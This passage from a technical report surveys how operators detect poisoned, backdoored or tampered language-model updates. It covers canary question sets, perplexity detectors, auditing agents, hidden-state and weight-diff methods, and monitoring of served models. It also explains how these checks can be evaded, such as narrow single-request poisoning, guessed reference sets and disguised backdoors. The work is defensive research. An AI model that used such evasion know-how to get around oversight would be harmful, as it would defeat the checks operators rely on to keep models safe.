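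Luo and colleagues then kept an update only if it did not worsen the prediction of an independent passage, which is the accept-or-reject rule with a threshold of zero. The smallest model kept 22 of 936 updates and ended with a perplexity only about 7% higher than the copy's. When the model trained on human-written text instead, the rule accepted 89 of 113 updates, so it did not reject updates indiscriminately. But the experiment had no attacker, and the check used the next real passage to arrive whenever there was one. An attacker might be able to supply that passage too, so a check against tampering needs text the operator stored in advance.

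### A detector with two sets of 100 questions

Antonelli and colleagues built such a check for a service that trains on a few examples from the user, answers the request and then restores the original weights. The provider keeps two private sets of 100 questions each, with a short, fixed answer to every question. One set contains harmful questions and answers from JailbreakBench, a public collection for testing safety. The other contains questions from GSM8K, with answers of 10 to 20 tokens that the original model wrote. Before any update, the model predicts its own words well, so a later change in perplexity probably comes from the update.

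For each harmful answer i, the provider calculates how far its perplexity fell,

Dᵢ = perplexity before the update − perplexity after it,

and then divides the average fall by the standard deviation of the falls:

d = mean(D) ÷ SD(D).

The provider flags the request if d is above a threshold chosen for that model. The table shows the calculation for two invented updates, using five harmful answers instead of 100.

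| Harmful answer | Perplexity before | After a broad change | Fall | After a narrow change | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 28 | 12 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 35 | 27 | 8 | 35 | 0 |
| Mean | | | 10 | | 10 |
| Standard deviation | | | 6.6 | | 22.4 |
| d | | | 1.5 | | 0.45 |

The average fall is the same in both cases, but only the broad change gets a high score, because d depends on how consistent the falls are.

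This alarm goes off when the model becomes better at predicting harmful answers, so it does not measure a capability drop. Antonelli and colleagues calculate the same score for the mathematics set but don't use it to trigger the alarm, so their results are not evidence that a loss of mathematical ability reveals tampering. The mathematics set is also an imperfect measure of ability, because its reference answers are the openings of the model's own answers, whether or not those were correct. A rise in perplexity shows that the model would now begin its answers differently, but it may still reach the same results.

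The thresholds were 0.91 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.56 for Llama 3 8B, 0.77 for Qwen3 8B and 0.66 for Gemma 7B. The researchers set each threshold on half of their requests and tested it on the other half. The detector caught every harmful request and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones, and none for the two Qwen models.

Each model's test had 49 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, so a 2% false alarm rate means one false alarm, and the true miss rate could still be about 6%. The harmless requests were general instructions and mathematics problems, which have little in common with the harmful ones. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a pharmacist's questions about overdoses, would be a harder test. Even so, a likelihood ratio of 50 or more is much better than any check for lost ability achieved on language models in the earlier experiments.

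This succeeded partly because the updates changed the models so broadly. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on examples from one of five categories of harm, such as cybercrime or harassment, and tested them on all five. For almost every pairing of training and test category, the models answered more than 85% of the requests harmfully at least once in ten attempts. A fixed set of 100 questions will detect a change that broad even if none of them resembles the attacker's. The harmful training examples also included the openings of answers. These probably resembled the openings in the reference set, which may have made the change easier to measure.

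Antonelli and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew or guessed the harmful set could probably evade the alarm. BaFFLe's validation data was private for the same reason, but an attacker there had to guess the data of many clients, while here they would have to guess only one set. Antonelli and colleagues took their set from a public collection, which is fine for an experiment, but a provider would have to write its own.

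### When updates last through a conversation

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, another group (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later tested the detector on a service that keeps its updates until the conversation ends. Qwen3 8B trained on each of a user's first 11 queries and then answered a twelfth. The group ran 100 attack sessions, 73 of which ended in a harmful answer, and 400 harmless sessions with queries from real conversations.

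At the published threshold of 0.77, the detector flagged none of the 100 attack sessions when it compared the final weights with the original ones. Feng and colleagues then recalibrated the threshold on half of the sessions, but no threshold with a false positive rate of 10% or less caught any attack in that half. This implies that more than a tenth of the harmless conversations there scored higher than every attack, so the threshold was not the main problem.

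They also scored each of the 11 updates separately and used the highest score. With this method, the published threshold flagged 80% of the attack sessions and 81% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1. A harmless session is flagged if any of its 11 scores exceeds the threshold, so if the scores were independent, a false positive rate of 14% per update would be enough to flag 81% of harmless sessions. The most favourable result came from a recalibrated threshold of 1.162, which flagged 12% of attack sessions (6 of 50) and 2.5% of harmless ones (5 of 200) in the half kept for testing. In the half used for calibration, the same threshold flagged 4% of attack sessions and 4.5% of harmless ones, so the apparent advantage may be luck.

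The detector failed because each attack changed the model's response to one particular request. When the researchers gave the updated model the final request without the preceding conversation, it answered harmfully 8% of the time. It did so for only 2.1% of the requests from the other 99 sessions, compared with 1% for the original model. These updates used queries without example answers, which may be why their effect spread less than in the earlier experiments.

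The reference set consisted of the 100 JailbreakBench questions from which the researchers had built the attacks, so it included each session's target. But if the perplexity of only one of the 100 answers falls, d is exactly 0.1, however large the fall. For d to pass 0.77, the perplexity of 38 answers would have to fall by the same amount. In the experiment, perplexity fell on average, but too unevenly for d to reach the threshold.

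### Screening the queries instead

Feng and colleagues also tried a defence that doesn't examine the weights. Qwen3Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, checked each of the first 11 queries separately, and the service ended the session at the first one it labelled unsafe. This stopped all 100 attacks before the final request. On average, the first flag came between the sixth and seventh query, so the attacked model had usually already trained on several of the attacker's queries. These updates last only for the session, so ending it removes them. A system that pools updates from many users would have to trace and undo the attacker's updates.

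The study doesn't report how often the screen would end harmless conversations, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. Even a low error rate per query would add up over 11 queries.

Screening worked because the attack queries became openly harmful. It would do little against poison like that of Draganov and colleagues, whose training examples were ordinary answers to ordinary questions, or against harmless-looking data that happens to weaken a model's safety. Testing the updated model can in principle catch both, because it doesn't depend on what the data looked like. It therefore makes sense for a service that trains on conversations to screen first and test the model afterwards, although nobody has shown how much testing would add.

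### Wide or local coverage

A canary set for reasoning can miss an update just as the harmful set can, and is probably more likely to. Feng and colleagues' updates barely affected the model's answers to 99 other harmful requests, so there is little reason to expect them to affect its arithmetic. Measuring perplexity instead of accuracy makes a small effect easier to detect, but only if the update changes how well the model predicts the stored texts.

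It may also create more false alarms. After honest legal training, some of Thede and colleagues' models wrote answers that were more than a third shorter. A model that has learned to write shorter answers will assign lower probability to long reference solutions, even if it can still solve the problems. An operator can reduce this effect by measuring only the final result of each solution, but this leaves fewer tokens to average.

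An operator could detect narrow changes by scoring each subject separately, as BaFFLe did with classes of images. Suppose the 100 harmful answers cover ten subjects, and an update lowers the perplexity of all ten answers in one subject by the same amount. The score for the whole set is 0.33, below all four thresholds, while the score for that subject is very high. But a score based on ten answers is noisy. If an update changes each answer's perplexity at random, with no overall direction, each subject has about a 2% chance of scoring above 0.77, and at least one of the ten will do so in roughly one update in six. The operator would have to raise the threshold or write more questions for each subject.

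Even this may be too coarse to detect a change that affects a single request. The provider could choose reference texts that resemble the current conversation, much as the target-aware version of RONI tested a spam filter on the message under attack. It would need a large stock of texts on many subjects and a way to pick the relevant ones. It would also have to compare each session with harmless ones on the same subject, since a conversation about poisons may make any text about poisons easier to predict.

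The best mixture of local and broad checks depends on how long updates last and how many users they affect. If a service discards its updates after one conversation, a narrow change can harm only that conversation, and local checks matter most. A permanent update affects every user, so the operator can justify a much larger test, which should cover many subjects, including ones unrelated to the new data.

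### How a canary set wears out

A canary set is useful only while its questions stay out of training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on six benchmarks and ordinary data scored 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on ordinary data alone. If an update lowered a model's true ability by five points while such a leak raised its score by 10.8, the operator would see a gain of 5.8 points.

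A reference set can leak without anyone copying it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes models that trained on reworded versions of some benchmark questions and then did better on other, unseen questions from the same benchmark, while their accuracy on a separate test stayed flat. So an operator who secretly picks 100 questions from a public benchmark may not have a secret test, because training on the rest of the benchmark can raise the score. Public tests can also lose their value quickly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that benchmark "increasingly contaminated" 18 months after the company published it.

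Labelling the questions offers limited protection. Some test designers add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that marks a document for developers to exclude from their training data. Canary strings and the detector called CANARY are both different from canary sets. According to the post *Reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce such a string, so documents containing it must have entered their training data. This doesn't prove that the test questions were included, since Google filters those out by other methods.

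If a model learns during use, canary questions sent through the live service can also leak into training, because the system may train on them immediately or store them as user data for the next update. The operator therefore has to switch off learning during the check and keep the questions out of the logs. Luo and colleagues restored the model's weights and working memory after every evaluation for this reason.

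Repeated use can make a reference set less reliable even if it never leaks. Suppose an update lowers the model's true score by 3.5 points, a drop that the 500-question paired test detects 80% of the time. If the team changes a setting and tries again after each rejection, and every new version is just as bad, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five versions passes, assuming independent errors. The team would then release a version that passed only by luck.

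*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) analyses how large a test must be to stay reliable over k rounds of such feedback. The required size grows only with log k if the operator tracks the best result on one overall score, but it can grow with √k if there are many separate scores and people can weight them as they like. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 would double the size in the first case and could multiply it by ten in the second. Scoring every subject separately can therefore require a much larger test if the results reach people who can influence the next update.

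Allouah and Duchi also attacked four collections of language-model benchmarks, using only feedback that a leaderboard might publish. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the best scores on the reused questions differed from those on fresh ones by at least 4.1 points on average in the worst tenth of trials. This figure rose to 8.4 points when the leaderboard showed results for each task. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes such gaps. They cite an earlier analysis of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little harm from ordinary reuse.

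An attacker who contributes to many updates may still learn something from each verdict, so it is safer not to tell contributors which questions an update failed, or even when it failed. An operator can also keep a second secret set and run it only every few months. If scores hold steady on the everyday set but fall on the second, the everyday questions have probably leaked or become less useful through repeated use, and the operator needs to recheck the updates that passed them.

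## Other signals: training data, hidden states and auditing agents

Even a well-kept canary set only tests the questions someone thought to include. The operator also has the training data, the weights of both versions and the intermediate values a model computes while answering. These may contain signs of tampering even when the canary score hasn't changed.

### Filtering the training data

Common data filters are poor at separating poisoned text from clean text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from a service that website owners use to feed AI crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Annotators found defects such as misused functions and broken logic in 66.5% of the sampled code. The public filters behind the StarCoder2 training set rejected only 6.4% of the service's code, compared with 5.0% of raw code from GitHub, which is a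 likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

One set of filters kept 51% of the poisoned text, another kept 13%, and a third kept almost none. But most of the removed text failed a rule about how many words contain letters, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. Zhang and colleagues also tested three published poisoning datasets that earlier work had shown to be effective. Each passed the filters at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of its clean counterpart's.

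These filters check a document's form and weren't designed to check whether it is true. Detectors that look for unusual examples do somewhat better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a trial of three such detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned and 5,040 harmless examples. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. The detectors flagged 2% of the data, so if few examples were duplicates, the best one caught about 38 of the 100 poisoned examples and flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. A flag is therefore useful evidence about a single example, but the remaining data would still be about 1.2% poison, slightly more than the dose that was enough in the *PoisonForge* experiments.

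Filters can catch crudely poisoned training data. In *Winter Soldier*, a standard quality classifier rated all the poisoned text as low quality, but Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to disguise it.

### An agent that investigates the update

A filter judges each example separately, while an investigator can form a suspicion from the data and test it on the model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this job to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The agent sees the training data and can question both the original model and the fine-tuned one. It decides for itself which of these tools to use, and in what order:

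- reading individual training examples
- getting a summary of the whole dataset, which a smaller model writes in chunks of 100 examples
- putting the same question to both models
- running HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or adapted to a pattern it has found in the data
- writing and running short programs.

The agent then gives the update a risk score from 0 to 10, and the operator rejects updates above a threshold.

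Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful and five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI models, auditing each one 20 times with every set of tools. The attacks included insecure code, disguised harmful text and a harmless dataset with 1% harmful examples mixed in. OpenAI's content filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. In the mixed dataset, it flagged only examples from the harmless 99%.

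| Tools available | Harmful audits caught, no false alarms | Harmful audits caught, 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The benchmark measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. The study includes no capability test, so the 19.4% is not an estimate of what a capability check would catch.

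The benchmark did badly on its own because several of the models misbehaved only when a prompt had the same form as those in their training data. The agent could learn that form from the data. In the attacks with disguised text, it worked out the disguise from a few examples and used it to write a question. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer.

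Giving the agent more tools also produced more false alarms, which is why the full set of tools has a lower AUROC than the training data alone. Some of these alarms had a real basis. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests. Others were misunderstandings, as when the agent mistook a dataset about proteins and disease for false medical information. Egler and colleagues add that a strong enough auditor can get even a harmless model to misbehave.

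The 1% false positive rate is the least certain number in the study, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five models. Even if the agent had cleared all five models every time, it might still flag up to about 45% of other honest updates.

The detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4% when ten agents with access to the data and both models ran the audit separately, and another agent read their reports and checked further. The hardest attack to detect used only sequences of numbers written by a misaligned model, which gave the agent almost nothing to be suspicious of. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably investigate better.

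An audit with access to the data and both models cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself. That makes auditing practical for a service that fine-tunes models for customers. Auditing is harder for updates like Cursor's, which draw on billions of tokens, because the agent can read only a small sample and even summarizing the data would take a lot of computation.

### Finding the task that changed

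The poison in *PoisonForge* affected only one kind of task, and an operator would have had to guess which. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, automate the search:

1. For each of 141 kinds of task, the original model writes short answers to up to 30 prompts.
2. Both models read these answers, and a program compares the probabilities they give to each possible next token. If these are p and q, with average m, the difference at one position is ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m). It is 0 if the models agree completely and 0.69 if they have no likely token in common.
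3. The program selects the three tasks with the largest average difference.
4. Both models answer the prompts for these tasks again, 90 times per task. The alarm goes off if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the updated model's answers and in none of the original's.

The researchers poisoned 108 copies of Llama 3.1 8B. In 53 of them, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers to the target task, and the method named the right task for 45 of these. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, which had learned to write "make sure" in its summaries. The likelihood ratio for a successful attack is therefore about 25, although 30 clean models are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 15%.

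Neither half of the method works well alone. Honest training also changes probabilities, so the poisoned task showed the largest difference in only 12 of the 108 models. Searching all 141 tasks for repeated phrases flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. The method also depends on the list including the poisoned task. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, 100 of the 108 models passed as clean. The method was also less accurate when the honest part of the training data covered many of the listed tasks. It identified the poisoned task in 8 of 12 poisoned models when the honest data covered 20 listed tasks, but in at most 2 when it covered 40 or 100.

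### What hidden states reveal

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer uses. Training can change these numbers before it visibly changes the model's answers. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tries to detect harmful training from this change using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection, then reconstructs the original numbers from them. Individual features often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a formatting style.

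CANARY needs the reference checkpoint, the updated model and 10 to 30 prompts on the subject of the training data. After training the autoencoder on the reference model, it works as follows:

1. Run each prompt through both models and subtract one hidden state from the other, at a layer near the middle.
2. Use the autoencoder to express the difference as features.
3. Remove the features that mostly reflect style and formatting.
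4. Reconstruct the difference from the remaining features, square its numbers and add them up.

In symbols, the score for a prompt is

S = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(h_updated − h_reference)))‖²,

where h is a hidden state, Enc and Dec are the two halves of the autoencoder, and "mask" is the removal of style features. The operator compares the average score with that of a clean fine-tune. The method needs no examples of harmful behaviour and generates no text.

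With Qwen2.5 0.5B, the AUROC was 1.000 when only 1% of the training examples contained harmful medical advice. The two models' generated answers showed no clear harm until that share reached 7.5%, even when the differences between the models were amplified.

This result comes from one very small model and one kind of harm. Parekh extends it to four models in the summary, but the detailed results for the other three (1 to 2 billion weights each) are for 5% or 10% contamination. Detection worked well on two of these, but the AUROC for SmolLM2 1.7B was about 0.82 because the scores of its clean versions varied much more. Fine-tuning the Qwen model with a small LoRA add-on, as many operators do, also lowered the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86.

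The gap between clean and contaminated scores also grew only slightly, from 3.3 standard deviations at 1% contamination to 3.7 at 20%. Twenty times as much harmful advice should probably move the hidden states much further, so the detector may be responding partly to some other difference between the training runs. Parekh's estimate that the method could work down to 0.3% assumes that the shift grows in proportion to the amount of harmful advice, but it did not do so here.

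A plain comparison of the two models' output probabilities may work as well as CANARY. In a separate test of distinguishing harmful prompts from others, both had an AUROC of 0.96. CANARY's advantage is that its features show where the change is. Suppressing a few of them in a contaminated model cut its rate of harmful answers from 70% to 10% without raising its perplexity.

CANARY did not detect every kind of bad training. After training on random tokens, its AUROC was about 0.5, the same as after training on a harmless legal persona. Training on random tokens may well damage a model's general abilities, so an ability test could catch it. Parekh did not run one, but the two checks could plausibly complement each other, with CANARY detecting harmful content and the canary set detecting general damage. An operator who acted on either alarm would also get the false alarms from both.

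### Reading the weights directly

An operator can also examine the change in the weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that subtracts the original weights from the updated ones, finds the main directions of the change and flags prompts that activate those directions unusually strongly. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), this method flags between 56% and 100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false positives, but only for behaviour that its calibration data contains.

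The method is more reliable with a stored reference checkpoint. On five backdoored models, it detected every backdoor when it could subtract the original weights. Without them, it caught every triggering prompt for two of the models, but for two others it caught only 6% to 7% while flagging about 10% of ordinary prompts.

A backdoor hidden from one kind of detection method can still be visible to another. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared backdoored models with their originals in 12 settings. The best method translates changes in the weights into a ranked list of words, and in 11 settings the top ten included a word naming the backdoor. Extra training to conceal the backdoor on ordinary inputs defeated methods based on outputs and hidden states, but not those based on weights. Other disguises defeated the weight-based methods, but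 the other methods could still detect the backdoor.

### Changes nobody announced

These checks all apply to updates the operator knows about. Someone with access to the servers could also change a model between approved updates. In three incidents in 2025, the chatbot Grok answered users on X under modified instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. Frequent monitoring of the served model's output probabilities can reveal such changes cheaply.

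The single-letter test from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the same prompt many times in two periods. For each possible first token of the reply, it averages the logarithm of the probability in each period, then calculates

S = average over tokens of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|.

These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, because of how servers group requests. So the test shuffles the responses between the periods many times and recalculates S each time. If almost no shuffle gives a value as large as the original, something has probably changed.

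Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 public model services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about some of these changes. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, so it is unclear how many of the 37 were real. Their test also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software.

Their later method, which uses prompts on which the model is almost undecided between two tokens, detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87. A test of algebra questions rarely detected changes that small. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. The provider's public log confirmed one of them, the replacement of a model with an entirely different one.

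The operator has to take new baseline measurements after every approved update. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that the sensitive prompts may also have to be found again after a change. This shouldn't cost much, since setting up the monitoring cost less than half a cent per service, or about $8 a year for a model that gets 1,750 updates. An alarm between updates would then be good evidence of an unapproved change, though an engineer replacing a server is a more likely cause than an attacker.

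### What to do after a capability alarm

A capability drop is a good enough reason to hold back an update, whatever caused it. The reference checkpoint can stay in service while the operator investigates:

1. Run both versions again on new questions, through the same servers, to rule out noise and serving faults.
2. If the drop remains, have an auditing agent examine the training data and both models, and compare their answers task by task.
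3. If the audit finds suspicious data, remove it and train again from the reference checkpoint.
4. If it finds nothing, treat the drop as ordinary forgetting and decide whether the update's benefits are worth the loss.

Auditing flagged updates can make the remaining alarms much more likely to be real. In the earlier example of 100,000 updates, 100 of them corrupt, the capability check flagged 60 corrupt updates and 1,998 honest ones. Suppose an auditing agent with a detection rate of 56% and a false positive rate of 1% then examines these 2,058 updates. It would flag about 34 corrupt updates and 20 honest ones, raising the share of real alarms from 3% to 63%. The true figure would probably be lower than 63%, because honest updates that damage a model's abilities may also weaken its refusals and lead the agent to flag them.

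But a capability drop shouldn't be the only trigger for an audit. The alarm would go off for only about 5% of updates poisoned like those in *PoisonForge*. If the agent could recognise 56% of such poisoned updates, auditing only after an alarm would catch about 3% of them. Auditing every update would catch 56%, but in the example it would also flag about 1,000 honest updates. An operator who can't investigate that many could audit every update that sets off the alarm, plus a random sample of the rest.

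Restoring the reference checkpoint doesn't remove the poison from the stored data, so the problem will return if the next scheduled update trains on the same data. If the checkpoint is corrupt or has a hidden weakness, the operator needs a version from before the tampering or a different model.

The table compares the signals, including the perplexity check that Antonelli and colleagues ran on secret reference texts.

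| Signal | Access needed | Corruption caught | Corruption missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability drop | Both versions and secret questions | Broad damage to abilities | Backdoors and small doses of poison that leave scores unchanged | Ordinary forgetting, noise, serving faults |
| Data filters | Training data | Crude or garbled text | Fluent text with false content | Unusual but honest text, such as technical documentation |
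| Auditing agent | Training data and both versions | About half of the harmful audits, including disguised text | Data with no visible sign of harm | Honest updates that weaken refusals; 1 in 100 audits, from only five models |
| Task-by-task comparison | Both versions' answers and token probabilities | Content planted in one kind of task | Tasks not on the list, content that appears rarely | Phrases learned honestly; 1 of 30 clean models |
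| Perplexity of secret harmful answers | Both versions' token probabilities | Broad shifts towards harmful answers | Changes limited to one request | At most 2% for single requests, far more over conversations |
| Hidden states (CANARY) | Both versions' internal numbers and prompts on the subject | Harmful medical advice, at 1% of the data in one small model | Random text; some harm in LoRA updates | None in the tests, which covered few kinds of honest training |
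| Weight changes | Both versions' weights | Backdoors whose behaviour appears in the calibration data | Other behaviour, and backdoors disguised in the weights | At most 1% of prompts |
| Output probabilities over time | Regular queries to the served model | Unapproved changes between updates | Very small LoRA changes, and anything inside an approved update | New hardware or software |
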